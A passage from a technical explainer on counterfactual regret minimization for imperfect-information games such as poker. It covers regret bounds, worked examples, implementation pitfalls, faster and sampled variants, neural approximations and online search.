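$$R^T_{\text{full}}(I) \le \max_a R^T(I,a) + \sum_{I' \text{ next after } I} \max\bigl(0, R^T_{\text{full}}(I')\bigr).$$

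A player's last decisions have no information sets after them, so their full regret equals their local regret. The theorem follows from substituting these values into the inequality one level up and repeating up to the root. The bound usually overstates the total regret, because it includes regret from the decisions after a check and after a bet even though no single plan can lead to both.

The proof needs perfect recall. A player who remembers their own moves cannot arrive at the same information set after two different actions, so the proof counts each regret only once. The player can also choose the best action at each information set separately. Lanctot gives a zero-sum game without perfect recall in which CFR fails to minimise average regret, although he extends the guarantee to some other games without it. The proof doesn't cover a bridge partnership treated as one player, because that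 player lacks perfect recall.

The local payoffs change from round to round because the opponent is learning and the player's own later decisions are changing. The same instability can mislead UCT, but regret matching handles it because its guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs.

### How fast the regret falls

Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between player $i$'s highest and lowest payoffs, $|\mathcal I_i|$ the player's number of information sets and $|A_i|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. Regret matching keeps the regret at each information set below $\Delta_i\sqrt{|A_i|\,T}$. Adding these up and dividing by $T$ gives

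$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}.$$

As with a single decision, if both players' average regrets are at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. The error therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The constant in this bound is very pessimistic. For player one in Kuhn poker, the bound is about 34/√*T*, so guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 would take about 11.5 million rounds. The technical report gives a tighter bound for poker. Each hand has a fixed probability of being dealt, and in any betting situation those probabilities add to one, so the bound depends on the number of betting situations, not the number of hands. For Kuhn poker it is about 11.3/√*T*, which lowers the requirement to 1.3 million rounds. A larger deck wouldn't increase the number of rounds, although each one would take longer.

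Lanctot and colleagues found a similar improvement for games in general. They replaced the number of information sets with a constant that depends on the game's structure and lies between the square root of that number and the number itself. In a version of Kuhn poker with 500 cards, each player has 1,000 information sets, but the constant is only about 45 for player one and 32 for player two.

### The algorithm

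For every action at every information set, the program stores an accumulated regret and a strategy sum, both starting at zero. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At every information set, use regret matching on the accumulated regrets to set the strategy for this round. If no regret is positive, mix evenly.
2. Walk through the game tree from the root, keeping track of each player's own reach and the others' reach, including chance.
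3. On the way back up from the leaves, calculate the expected payoff of each action at each history, and of the current mix of actions.
4. For each action, take its payoff minus the payoff of the mix, multiply by the **others' reach**, and add the result to the accumulated regret. Do this for every history in the information set.
5. Multiply the current probability of each action by the player's **own reach**, and add the result to the strategy sum.
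6. Return to step 1 until the time runs out, then divide the strategy sums at each information set by their total. The result is the average strategy, which is the program's output.

If $w_t$ is player $i$'s own reach at $I$ in round $t$, the average strategy is

$$\bar\sigma_i(I,a) = \frac{w_1\,\sigma_i^1(I,a) + \dots + w_T\,\sigma_i^T(I,a)}{w_1 + \dots + w_T}.$$

This formula has to include the player's own probability of reaching the information set, although the regrets leave it out. The guarantee is for a player who picks one round at random and uses that round's strategy for the whole game, so the average strategy has to reproduce that player's behaviour at every information set, including how often they reach it.

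Suppose that in one round player one checks with the queen 90% of the time and calls a later bet 20% of the time. In another round, the same player checks with the queen 10% of the time and always calls. A player who picks one of these two strategies at random checks half the time. They plan to check and then call with probability (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1)/2 = 0.14, so after checking they should call with probability 0.14/0.5 = 0.28, which matches the formula. A plain average of 20% and 100% would give 60%.

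Memory often limits which games can be solved this way. In *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the memory needed for two-player limit Texas hold'em at 523 terabytes. This assumes about 10¹³ information sets, fewer than Schmid's 3 × 10¹⁴, because hands that differ only by a swap of suits can share an entry.

### A run on the game with two branches

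In the game of Lisý and colleagues, the first player moves without knowing which branch was chosen at random, and the second player moves only in branch B. In equilibrium, the first player goes left half the time and the second player goes left a third of the time.

Each player has one information set. If the first player goes left with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the first player's counterfactual values are ½ + (3/2)$q$ for left and 3/2 − (3/2)$q$ for right. For the second player, the others' reach is $p/2$ for the history where the first player went left and $(1-p)/2$ for the other. The second player's counterfactual values are therefore −(3/2)$p$ for left and −(3/2)(1 − $p$) for right.

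In round 1, both players mix evenly. Left is worth 1.25 to the first player, right 0.75 and the mix 1, so the regrets are +0.25 for left and −0.25 for right. Both of the second player's actions are worth −0.75, so the second player has no regret.

In round 2, the first player therefore always goes left, while the second still mixes evenly. Going left is now worth −1.5 to the second player, going right is worth 0, and the mix is worth −0.75. The second player's regrets become −0.75 for left and +0.75 for right, so from round 3 the second player always goes right.

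The table continues this for ten rounds, with both players updating together. Anyone writing a CFR program can compare its output with these figures.

| Round | First player: probability of left | Second player: probability of left | First player's accumulated regrets (left, right) | Second player's accumulated regrets (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25, −0.75 | −0.75, +0.75 |
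| 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.25, +0.25 | −2.25, +0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25, +0.75 | −2.25, +0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.25, +0.75 | −0.75, +0.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −2.25, +0.75 | +0.75, +0.75 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.75, +0.75 | +1.5, 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | +0.25, +0.75 | +1.5, −1.5 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 1 | +1.75, +0.25 | +1.5, −2.25 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 1 | +2, −1.5 | +1.5, −1.125 |

The payoff of 1 in branch A affects the second player in round 2, through the first player's strategy. It enters only the first player's values, adding ½ to the value of going left. In round 1, that ½ is the whole difference between the first player's two actions, so it is the only reason the first player switches to left. This changes the others' reach at the second player's information set, which makes the second player switch to right. If the payoff were 0, no regret would arise and both players would keep mixing evenly, which is the equilibrium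 of that game. A search that starts in branch B cannot capture this effect because it never updates the first player's decision.

Each player moves at most once in this game, so a player's own reach probability is always 1 and the average strategy is an unweighted average over rounds.

| After | First player: average probability of left | Second player: average probability of left | Sum of exploitabilities |
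|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 rounds | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 100 rounds | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

The second player's average is 0.33 after three rounds only by coincidence, and it soon moves away from one third. From 10 rounds to 100, the sum of exploitabilities falls by a factor of about 3.2, close to the √10 the bound suggests. After 10,000 rounds, regret matching guarantees that the first player's average is within 0.035 of one half and the second player's is within 0.024 of one third.

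### The first results in poker

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em. The full game was too large to solve, so they grouped similar hands and solved the resulting smaller game, called an abstraction. Their largest abstraction had 1.65 × 10¹² states and 57 million information sets, about a hundred times as many states as any abstraction earlier methods had solved.

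They ran two billion rounds, each on a random sample of the cards, in less than 14 days on four processors. Within the abstraction, the resulting strategy could lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds. Across abstractions of different sizes, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of information sets, whereas the general bound allows it to grow with the square of that number.

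Low exploitability within an abstraction does not guarantee low exploitability in the real game, where an opponent can take advantage of differences between hands that the program treats as identical. The researchers couldn't calculate exploitability in the full game, so they compared strategies by playing matches. Strategies from larger abstractions consistently beat those from smaller ones, and the strategy from the largest beat the one from the smallest by 20 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Another CFR strategy beat all four programs from the bankroll event of the 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition. These results support using larger abstractions, but they don't measure how much a dedicated opponent could have won.

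### Hedge at each information set

The decomposition theorem works with any local learner that has low regret. To use Hedge, the program replaces regret matching in step 1 with

$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a) \propto \exp\bigl(\eta\,R^T(I,a)\bigr).$$

Using accumulated regrets instead of accumulated payoffs makes no difference here, because the two differ by the same amount for every action. The other steps, including the reach weighting, stay the same.

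In the game with two branches, Hedge with $\eta = 1$ changes the players' strategies more gradually than regret matching does. The first player goes left with probability 0.5, 0.62 and 0.73 in the first three rounds, and the second player with probability 0.5, 0.5 and 0.41. After ten rounds, the average probabilities of going left are 0.48 and 0.25, and the exploitabilities add up to 0.17, about half the total for regret matching.

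Hedge's theoretical advantage with many actions carries over to the whole game. If $A$ is the number of actions at each information set, the regret bound grows with $\sqrt{\ln A}$ instead of $\sqrt{A}$.

The drawback is still the step size, and the reach weights make it worse. If chance leads to an information set only once in a million deals, its counterfactual payoffs are about a million times smaller than the game's actual payoffs. A value of $\eta$ that suits common decisions would leave the strategy there nearly uniform for a very long time, a problem that regret matching doesn't have.

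### Hedge over complete plans, efficiently

Hedge over complete plans is feasible after all. In *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed how to compute exactly the same strategies without listing the plans. "Multiplicative weights" is another name for Hedge.

The method relies on a plan's total payoff being a sum of contributions from its actions. Each payoff at the end of the game is credited to the player's last action before it, weighted by the others' probability of reaching that ending. Hedge weights each plan by the exponential of its total, which turns the sum into a product with one factor $b$ for each action in the plan.

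With the queen, player one in Kuhn poker can bet, check and then fold, or check and then call. The weights of these three options add up to

$$b_{\text{bet}} + b_{\text{check}}\,(b_{\text{fold}} + b_{\text{call}}).$$

The jack and the king have similar expressions. Multiplying all three together gives the total weight of all 27 plans, using only 12 factors. With a 100-card deck, 400 factors would be enough for about 5 × 10⁴⁷ plans.

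In each round, the program first updates the factors. It then works upwards from the player's last decisions and calculates the total weight $K(I)$ of all ways to continue from each information set:

$$K(I) = \sum_a b(I,a) \prod_{I' \text{ next after } a} K(I').$$

The probability of choosing $a$ at $I$ is $a$'s term in this sum divided by $K(I)$. All factors start at 1, so player one initially checks with the queen with probability 2/3, because two of the three options begin with a check. CFR would start with a probability of 1/2. The time for this calculation grows only linearly with the total number of actions across the player's information sets.

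Farina and colleagues compare the regret bounds of the three methods. Let $Q$ be one more than the largest number of information sets that can be reached under a single plan. For player one in Kuhn poker, $Q$ is 7.

| Method | Regret grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| CFR with regret matching | $Q\sqrt{A}\,\sqrt{T}$ |
| CFR with Hedge | $Q\sqrt{\ln A}\,\sqrt{T}$ |
| Hedge over complete plans | $\sqrt{Q}\,\sqrt{\ln A}\,\sqrt{T}$ |

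When $Q$ is a million, the bound for Hedge over complete plans is a thousand times smaller than the bound for CFR with Hedge, ignoring constant factors. The last-round strategy of an optimistic version also converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, given a suitable schedule of step sizes. The paper proves fast convergence with a constant step size only for games whose table of plans has a single equilibrium.

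Farina and colleagues themselves say that CFR methods perform best in practice in most games, even though other methods have better bounds. CFR with regret matching is therefore a sensible first choice, and the kernelized method is worth trying when the user needs a guarantee for the last round's strategy.

### Implementation errors and how they show

Many errors in a CFR program still produce a plausible strategy. The best protection is to run the program on a small game and calculate the exploitability of the average strategies at regular intervals. If the players update simultaneously, their exploitabilities add up to at most the sum of the largest positive regret at each information set, taken over both players and divided by the number of rounds. A higher total means the regrets or the averages are wrong.

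**Averaging without reach weights** can make exploitability level off above zero, even though the recorded regrets fall as they should. This error doesn't show up in the game with two branches because each player's own reach is always 1. In Kuhn poker, player two acts only once per hand, so the error affects only player one's responses to a bet after a check. Leduc is a better test because both players can act several times per hand.

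The exploitability of the last round's strategy jumps up and down instead of falling steadily. In round 100 of the run with regret matching, the first player always goes left. An opponent who knew this would go right and win 0.5 more per game than in equilibrium. The first player's average strategy loses only 0.007 to a best response.

**Weighting regrets by the player's own reach** can make the recorded regrets small while the strategy stays bad. In the game with two branches, both of the second player's histories would get a weight of 1, whatever the first player did. Left and right would then each be worth −3, so the second player would never have regret and would always mix evenly. The first player would always go left from round 2. Recorded regret per round would approach zero, but the exploitabilities would add up to about 0.75.

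**Weighting the average by the others' reach** leaves the regrets correct but gives too much weight to rounds in which the opponent's moves often led to the decision. Unlike leaving out the weights, this mistake can affect a player who acts only once. In Kuhn poker, player two's only equilibrium strategy is to bluff with the jack one third of the time and call with the queen one third of the time, so averages that don't settle near one third are a warning sign.

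A recursive program visits an information set once for each history in it. If it recalculates the strategy at each visit, it may use one strategy when the opponent holds the jack and another when the opponent holds the king, even within the same iteration. The results then depend on the order in which the program goes through the deals. Calculating all strategies at the start of each iteration prevents this.

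The comparison with recorded regrets needs care when the players update in turn, as they do in many programs, because the two players' regrets then refer to different pairs of strategies. The average payoffs therefore no longer cancel in the proof that low regret leads to equilibrium. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) cites an example in which both players have zero regret but their average strategies are highly exploitable, and states a version of the theorem for alternating updates. A best-response calculation is a safer test of such a program than its recorded regrets.

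## Choosing a faster or sampled version for a large game

CFR visits every history in every round, and it stores an accumulated regret and a strategy sum for every action at every information set. In a large game, this may take too much time, too much memory, or both. The right version of CFR depends on which limit the user reaches first.

### When the program can traverse the whole tree

The simplest test is to time one round. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports that practical runs usually stop after 100 to 1,000 rounds. In a version of Goofspiel with 98 million histories, one round took Lanctot and colleagues 110 seconds in 2009, so 1,000 rounds would have taken about 30 hours.

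While updating one player, the program can skip any part of the tree that the opponent's current strategy never reaches, so later rounds can take much less computation than the first. In Latent Tic-Tac-Toe, where players see each move one turn late, the first round visited 142 million nodes and some later rounds visited only 5 million.

If full traversal is feasible, several versions of CFR usually converge faster than the plain one. In the table, $r^t$ is the counterfactual regret from round $t$ alone, and $R^t$ is the accumulated regret after round $t$. The average strategy weights each round's strategy by the player's own reach, and the last column gives an additional weight.

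| Version | Accumulated regret | Weight of round $t$ in the average |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | $R^{t-1} + r^t$ | 1 |
| CFR+ | $\max(R^{t-1} + r^t,\,0)$ | $t$ |
| Linear CFR | $R^{t-1} + t\,r^t$ | $t$ |
| Discounted CFR | $d_t R^{t-1} + r^t$ | $t^2$ |
| Predictive CFR+ | as in CFR+, but the next strategy uses $\max(R^t + r^t,\,0)$ | a power of $t$ |

### CFR+

*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) reported that CFR+ was typically at least ten times faster than earlier algorithms. CFR+ replaces regret matching with regret matching⁺, updates the players in turn, and gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy.

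The floor at zero removes a delay that occurred in the run of plain CFR on the game with two branches. Going left became the first player's better action in round 7, but the player did not use it until round 9, because the regret for going left had fallen to −2.25 and had to climb back above zero first.

On the same game, the first player's probability of going left under CFR+ is 1, 0.2, 0.47, 0.68 and 0.77 after the first five updates. After ten updates, the weighted averages are 0.47 for the first player and 0.34 for the second. Their exploitabilities add up to 0.07, compared with 0.35 for plain CFR and 0.17 for CFR with Hedge after ten rounds.

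This advantage doesn't follow from the proven bound, which falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, as for plain CFR, but with a constant twice as large. Brown and Sandholm observe that CFR+ usually converges faster than $1/T$, though they also give a game with two actions per player where CFR+ converges more slowly than $1/T$.

Even the $1/\sqrt{T}$ bound lacked a valid proof for a few years, because the original argument ignored the effect of updating the players in turn. In the counterexample, each player picks 0 or 1, and player one wins a point only if both pick 1. Suppose both alternate between 0 and 1 in step. Player one's regrets use the two current choices, so player one seems to win whenever winning is possible. Player two's regrets use player one's next choice, which is always the opposite, so player two seems never to lose. Neither has any regret, but their average strategies each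 pick 1 half the time, and player one could gain by always picking 1 instead.

*Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* corrected the proof. With alternating updates, the sum of exploitabilities is at most the sum of the average regrets minus player one's average improvement from each update. In the counterexample, each update leaves player one worse off by half a point on average, which accounts for the gap between exploitability and regret. Regret matching and regret matching⁺ never make a player worse off against the opponent's current strategy, so for CFR and CFR+ the extra term can only tighten the bound.

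Linear averaging is sound for CFR+, but Schmid warns that the proof does not extend to plain CFR. Brown and Sandholm proved that any non-decreasing weights are safe for CFR+, and found that weighting by $t^2$ was faster in practice than weighting by $t$.

### Discounted CFR

CFR+ still gives every round equal weight in the regrets, so one terrible early action can affect play for a long time. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. An even mix in the first round loses 333,333 on average, which leaves regrets of 333,333 for the first action and 333,334 for the second. The second action is better by only 1 per round, which is tiny relative to these totals, so play shifts towards it slowly. CFR+ needs 471,407 rounds before it always picks the second action. Linear CFR, which gives round $t$ a weight of $t$ in both the regrets and the average,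 needs 970 rounds.

Discounted CFR shrinks old regrets by a factor that depends on their sign. With the recommended settings, the factor $d_t$ for positive regrets is

$$d_t = \frac{(t-1)^{1.5}}{(t-1)^{1.5}+1},$$

and negative regrets are halved every round. By round 101 the factor for positive regrets is 0.999, so the program forgets quickly at first and then hardly at all. Both linear and discounted CFR have proven bounds that differ from plain CFR's only by a constant factor, about 1.15 for linear CFR's regret.

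Brown and Sandholm tested these versions on four late-stage positions from no-limit Texas hold'em and on five-card Goofspiel. Discounted CFR matched or beat CFR+ in every test. It was usually two or three times better in poker and nearly identical in Goofspiel. Linear CFR did best over moderate runs in the two poker positions with \$500 in the pot and up to \$20,000 left to lose, where a bad bet is very expensive. It did poorly in Goofspiel, and CFR+ appeared to overtake it in very long runs.

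Combining the versions doesn't necessarily help. Linear CFR with a floor at zero did worse than either linear CFR or CFR+. Discounted CFR usually did as well with a floor as without one, but with the floor its exploitability occasionally jumped and took many rounds to come back down.

### Predictive CFR+ and the current ranking

Predictive CFR+ runs the predictive version of regret matching⁺ at every information set. It counts the latest regrets twice when it sets the next strategy but only once in the running totals, so a wrong prediction does not stay in the totals.

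*Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020) compared predictive CFR+ with CFR+, linear CFR and discounted CFR on 18 games. Predictive CFR+ was much faster in all but two poker games, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. Similarly, Brown and Sandholm found that counting the latest regrets twice made discounted CFR worse in all four of their poker positions.

The ranking had changed little by February 2026, when *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* still described the predictive rule as the best on most benchmarks but not on poker. The paper suggests that the rule's slow worst case may be part of the reason. In one game with three actions per player, the error falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, because the total size of a player's regrets can shrink, which makes the player's strategy unstable and harder for the opponent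 to predict.

The same paper proposes a rule that prevents this shrinkage and matched or beat the predictive rule in the paper's experiments. The proposed rule's faster $1/T$ guarantee extends to CFR only in games with a fully mixed equilibrium, one that gives every action at every information set some probability. The guarantee doesn't cover Kuhn poker, the smallest standard poker game, which has no such equilibrium because player two must always fold the jack to a bet.

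Discounted CFR is the best-supported first choice for poker, and predictive CFR+ is the best-supported first choice for most other games. Linear CFR is worth adding to the comparison when some actions are disastrous and there is time for only a few hundred rounds. The ranking depends so much on the game that a trial on a smaller version of the same game is better evidence than any published average.

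### Limit hold'em and parallel computing

In January 2015, Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin reported in *Science* that they had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em with CFR+. A best response to their program, Cepheus, wins an average of 0.000986 big blinds per hand, or about one cent when the big blind is \$10.

The computation had to be spread over many machines. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) describes how the researchers cut the game after the second betting round. One machine handled the part above the cut and sent the probabilities of reaching each subtree to the other machines, which returned values. In every round of computation, the first machine had to wait for the others, and they had to wait for it.

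Kim and Sandholm's method splits the game tree into levels by depth and stores each level as a sparse matrix. Moving probabilities down the tree or values up it then becomes a series of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. The method produces the same strategies as ordinary CFR. Kim and Sandholm compared it with the C++ version of CFR in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's general library for games.

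| Game | Nodes | Speed relative to OpenSpiel |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 58 | 360 times slower |
| Leduc poker | 9,400 | 1.9 times slower |
| Liar's dice | 290,000 | 1.5 times faster |
| Small Battleship | 2.3 million | 210 times faster |
| Large Battleship | 52 million | about 4,100 times faster |

OpenSpiel runs on a CPU and isn't specialised for any one game, so these figures overstate the gain over a good dedicated solver. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that the GPU method is much slower than PokerRL, an open-source poker solver, running on a single CPU thread.

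Their own program is built for poker decisions that must be made within seconds. It uses five threads and a GPU, and searches to the end of the current betting round, where a neural network estimates the remaining value. For a position after the first three shared cards are dealt, with over a billion histories in the tree, one CFR iteration takes 47 to 54 milliseconds. This is 3.3 to 3.4 times faster than with one thread, and allows about 100 iterations in five seconds. On a position from the last betting round, solved to the end without the network, the program's strategy was about one seventh as exploitable as PokerRL's after the same running time, with both discounted CFR and predictive CFR+.

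### When only a sample is affordable

Monte Carlo CFR, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses only some of the leaves in each round. Let $q(z)$ be the probability that the sample includes leaf $z$. The program estimates the counterfactual value of an information set $I$ as

$$\tilde v_i(\sigma, I) = \sum_{z} \frac{1}{q(z)}\,\pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h)\,\pi^{\sigma}(h,z)\,u_i(z),$$

where the sum covers the sampled leaves below $I$, and $h$ is the history in $I$ that leads to $z$. A leaf appears with probability $q(z)$ and counts $1/q(z)$ times when it does, so its average contribution is the same as in a full traversal. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that every leaf has some chance of appearing.

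Outcome sampling plays the game once per round and uses only the leaf it reaches. Suppose player one in Kuhn poker holds the queen, checks, and faces a bet. Player two always bets with the king and bets with the jack half the time. Player one checks with the queen half the time and then calls a bet half the time. A full traversal gives counterfactual values of −1/6 for calling and −1/4 for folding. Their average is −5/24, so the regret for calling rises by 1/24.

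Now suppose the sampled play is queen against king, check, bet, call. Player one loses 2. The update works as follows:

1. The probability of this play is 1/6 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/24, so the importance weight is 24.
2. The others' reach is 1/6, so the estimated value of calling is 24 × 1/6 × (−2) = −8.
3. The sample contains no leaf after a fold, so the estimated value of folding is 0, and the current even mix is worth −4.
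4. The regret for calling changes by −8 − (−4) = −4, and the regret for folding by +4.

This update has the wrong sign and is 96 times too large. It is correct only on average over all possible plays.

| Player two's card and player one's reply | Probability | Change in regret for calling |
|---|---|---|
| King, call | 1/24 | −4 |
| King, fold | 1/24 | +2 |
| Jack, call | 1/48 | +4 |
| Jack, fold | 1/48 | +2 |
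| Any other play | 7/8 | 0 |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the results gives 1/24, as it should. But the standard deviation is about 1.12, or 27 times the average. With fixed strategies, the typical error in the estimated average would shrink to the size of the regret only after about 720 plays.

External sampling is less noisy. It samples the cards and the opponent's moves but tries every action of the player it is updating. The probability of sampling a leaf then equals the others' reach, so the two cancel and the program can use the payoffs directly. Against the king, calling gets −2, folding −1 and the mix −1.5, so the regret for calling changes by −0.5. Against a bluffing jack, it changes by +1.5. These cases have probabilities of 1/6 and 1/12, so the average change is again 1/24, but about 130 rounds now give the same precision as 720 did before.

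### What sampling costs and saves

An external-sampling round takes longer than a single play, but if the players make roughly equal numbers of decisions, it visits only about the square root of the number of histories in the game. In a game with 100 million histories, it visits around 10,000. Lanctot and colleagues proved that, with 95% probability, the regret of external sampling is at most about 7.3 times the bound for full traversal. The bound for outcome sampling is larger than the external-sampling bound by a factor of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability of sampling any relevant leaf.

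In one Goofspiel experiment, each iteration took 110 seconds with full traversal, 0.15 seconds with external sampling and 0.00015 seconds with outcome sampling. Both sampled versions brought the sum of exploitabilities below 0.5 after visiting a few million nodes, while full traversal needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat full traversal in all four test games, though only narrowly in Latent Tic-Tac-Toe. Outcome sampling was the best of the three in Goofspiel but did worse than full traversal in Latent Tic-Tac-Toe. It is also the only one of the three that works when the program can play the game but cannot go back and try other moves.

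A sampled program visits each information set in only some of the rounds, which affects how it must compute the average strategy. Lanctot's version of external sampling updates a player's strategy sums while updating the opponent's regrets. During that update, the player's own moves are sampled from their current strategy, so how often the program reaches an information set already reflects the player's own reach probability. The program can therefore add the current probabilities to the sums without multiplying by own reach, which would count that probability twice.

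Improvements designed for full traversal may not help sampled versions. Brown and Sandholm cite a finding by Neil Burch that the floor and linear averaging of CFR+ do not help Monte Carlo CFR. Noise is one likely reason the floor doesn't help. In the outcome-sampling example, folding is the worse action, and its regret should fall by 1/24 per round. But when its regret is zero, the floor discards every negative change and keeps the +4 that occurs one time in 24, so the regret rises by 1/6 on average.

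Linear discounting beat ordinary Monte Carlo CFR in both poker positions that Brown and Sandholm tested, especially the one where larger mistakes were possible. After every ten million nodes, they multiplied all the regrets and strategy sums by $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of such periods so far.

### How this differs from Monte Carlo tree search

Outcome sampling looks a lot like MCTS. Both play the game through from a starting point, choose moves from stored statistics and update those statistics along the path.

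| | MCTS with UCT | Monte Carlo CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for each action | Visit count and average result | Accumulated regret and strategy sum |
| Weight of a sampled result | 1 | Others' reach divided by the probability of the sample |
| Output | The best move at the current position | Average probabilities for every information set |

Replacing UCT with regret matching or Exp3, as Lisý did, removes part of the difference between tree search and Monte Carlo CFR, because these rules divide a result by the probability of the chosen move. Monte Carlo CFR also divides by the probability of the player's own earlier moves. In the example, player one checks with probability 1/2 and later calls with probability 1/2. Dividing the result of −2 by the probability of the call gives −4, and dividing that by the probability of the check gives −8.

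Without that second division, the regrets would depend on the player's own reach probability, and the theorem on the sum of counterfactual regrets would no longer apply.

### When the tables do not fit in memory

Sampling saves time but not memory. One way to save memory is abstraction, which shrinks the tables of regrets by grouping similar hands. Another is to train a neural network to estimate the regrets from a description of the situation, so that what it learns about one hand also affects its play with similar hands.

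Deep CFR (Noam Brown and colleagues, 2019) was an early method of this kind. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, summarise how it works. In each round, the program samples parts of the tree, saves the resulting regrets in a large buffer and trains a new network on the buffer's contents. A second buffer holds strategies from all rounds, and a network trained on it provides the average strategy. Training on samples from all rounds works for plain CFR, where the accumulated regret is a sum over rounds, and for linear CFR, where it is a weighted sum. It does not work for CFR+ or its discounted relatives, because the effect of a floor depends on the order in which regrets arrive.

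Xu and colleagues train each network on the previous network's output, floored at zero and discounted, plus the new samples. They use advantages rather than counterfactual regrets, which are weighted by the other players' probability of reaching the information set. That probability can differ by many orders of magnitude between information sets, which makes counterfactual regrets hard for a network to learn. Advantages leave out this weighting.

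To reduce noise, they borrow a method from DREAM, an earlier successor to Deep CFR. Another network predicts the result of each action, and the importance weight applies only to the error in that prediction. If the program chooses a call with probability 0.1 and loses 2, the plain estimate for calling is −2/0.1 = −20. If the network predicted −1.5, the estimate becomes −1.5 + (−2 + 1.5)/0.1 = −6.5. The estimate stays unbiased even if the prediction is poor, because the program uses the prediction itself as the estimate when it does not choose the action.

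In tests on eight small games, the two new methods usually reached low exploitability faster than DREAM and a version of Deep CFR. All four methods were then trained on a larger poker game and played against five rule-based opponents. The new methods won an average of 11.6 and 11.3 chips per hand, while DREAM lost 2.0 and Deep CFR lost 7.8. The method that predicts the next round's advantages won 11.3, so prediction brought no visible benefit in this game either. These matches are evidence of stronger play against simple opponents, but they do not measure exploitability.

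### What approximation does to the guarantee

The bounds for Monte Carlo CFR allow for sampling noise because the errors average out over many rounds, but a network's errors may not. If a network overrates calling with a certain kind of hand in every round, exploitability may level off above zero however long training continues. When each network learns from the previous one's output, an error can also pass from round to round. The network for the average strategy can add its own errors even if the regrets are accurate.

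Using advantages also changes what is calculated. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a weighted form of CFR, but the original theorem does not cover weights that depend on the opponent's play and differ between information sets. In the Kuhn poker example where player two starts bluffing halfway through, leaving out the others' reach gives calling and folding with the queen the same value, so even a perfectly trained network's output would not show which is better.

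A table is therefore preferable whenever it fits in memory. If it doesn't, the neural method should first run on a version of the game small enough to solve exactly, where the user can measure how much exploitability the approximation adds.

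## Searching during play without losing the guarantee

CFR and its faster versions usually compute a strategy for the whole game before play starts. A chess program does most of its work after the opponent has moved, when it can spend all its time on the current position. A program can do the same in a game with hidden information, but it must also account for parts of the game that play can no longer reach. It can keep sampling those parts or store a few numbers that summarise them.

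### Sampling from the start of the game

Online Outcome Sampling (OOS), which Lisý and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the game with branches A and B, keeps sampling the whole game. It is based on outcome sampling, the form of Monte Carlo CFR that follows a single line of play in each round. Like MCTS, OOS builds its tree during the search, adding at most one information set per sample. Once a match is under way, it directs a fraction δ of its samples towards the current position and lets the rest go anywhere in the game. Every sample starts at the root, so the search also keeps updating decisions the players have already made.

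Suppose the second player has to move in branch B and uses OOS with δ = 0.9. OOS steers 90% of the samples to branch B and splits the other 10% evenly between the branches, so branch A gets 5% of the samples instead of its usual 50%. Dividing by the sampling probability makes each sample of branch A count ten times as much as it would without steering, and each sample of branch B about half as much. The payoff in branch A therefore keeps its full influence on the first player's strategy, and through it on the second player's. With δ = 1, the program would never sample branch A and would end up with an even mix.

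Steering also changes how much old samples count relative to new ones. In an example from Lisý and colleagues, 1,000 of the first million samples reach a certain position, so each counts 1,000 times. Once the match arrives there, steering sends half of the next million samples there, and each of those counts only twice. The 1,000 early samples, made when the strategies were still poor, would then have as much total weight as the 500,000 later ones. OOS therefore multiplies the later updates by a correction factor, 500 in this case.

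If δ is below 1, the program can still sample every line of play, so OOS remains a form of Monte Carlo CFR. Lisý and colleagues use this to prove that, with enough samples, its strategy comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

### Results against information-set search

The experiments compared OOS with two versions of information-set MCTS, one choosing moves with UCT and the other with regret matching. They used three small games: six-card Goofspiel with hidden bids, Liar's Dice with one die per player, and a poker game with nine cards and two betting rounds. In Liar's Dice, players take turns raising a claim about all the dice until someone challenges it.

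When the programs searched from the start of the game for up to half an hour, OOS came closest to equilibrium in all three games. To test play with 0.1 to 1.6 seconds per move, the researchers combined the statistics from 500 matches into one strategy and measured its exploitability. In Goofspiel, information-set search became more exploitable as it got more time, and OOS was less exploitable at every setting. In Liar's Dice, OOS improved steadily while information-set search gained little beyond 0.4 seconds. But in poker, information-set search was less exploitable than OOS with its default settings.

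The table shows how often OOS won matches, averaged over the two seats and counting a draw as half a win.

| Game | Time per move | Against UCT | Against regret matching |
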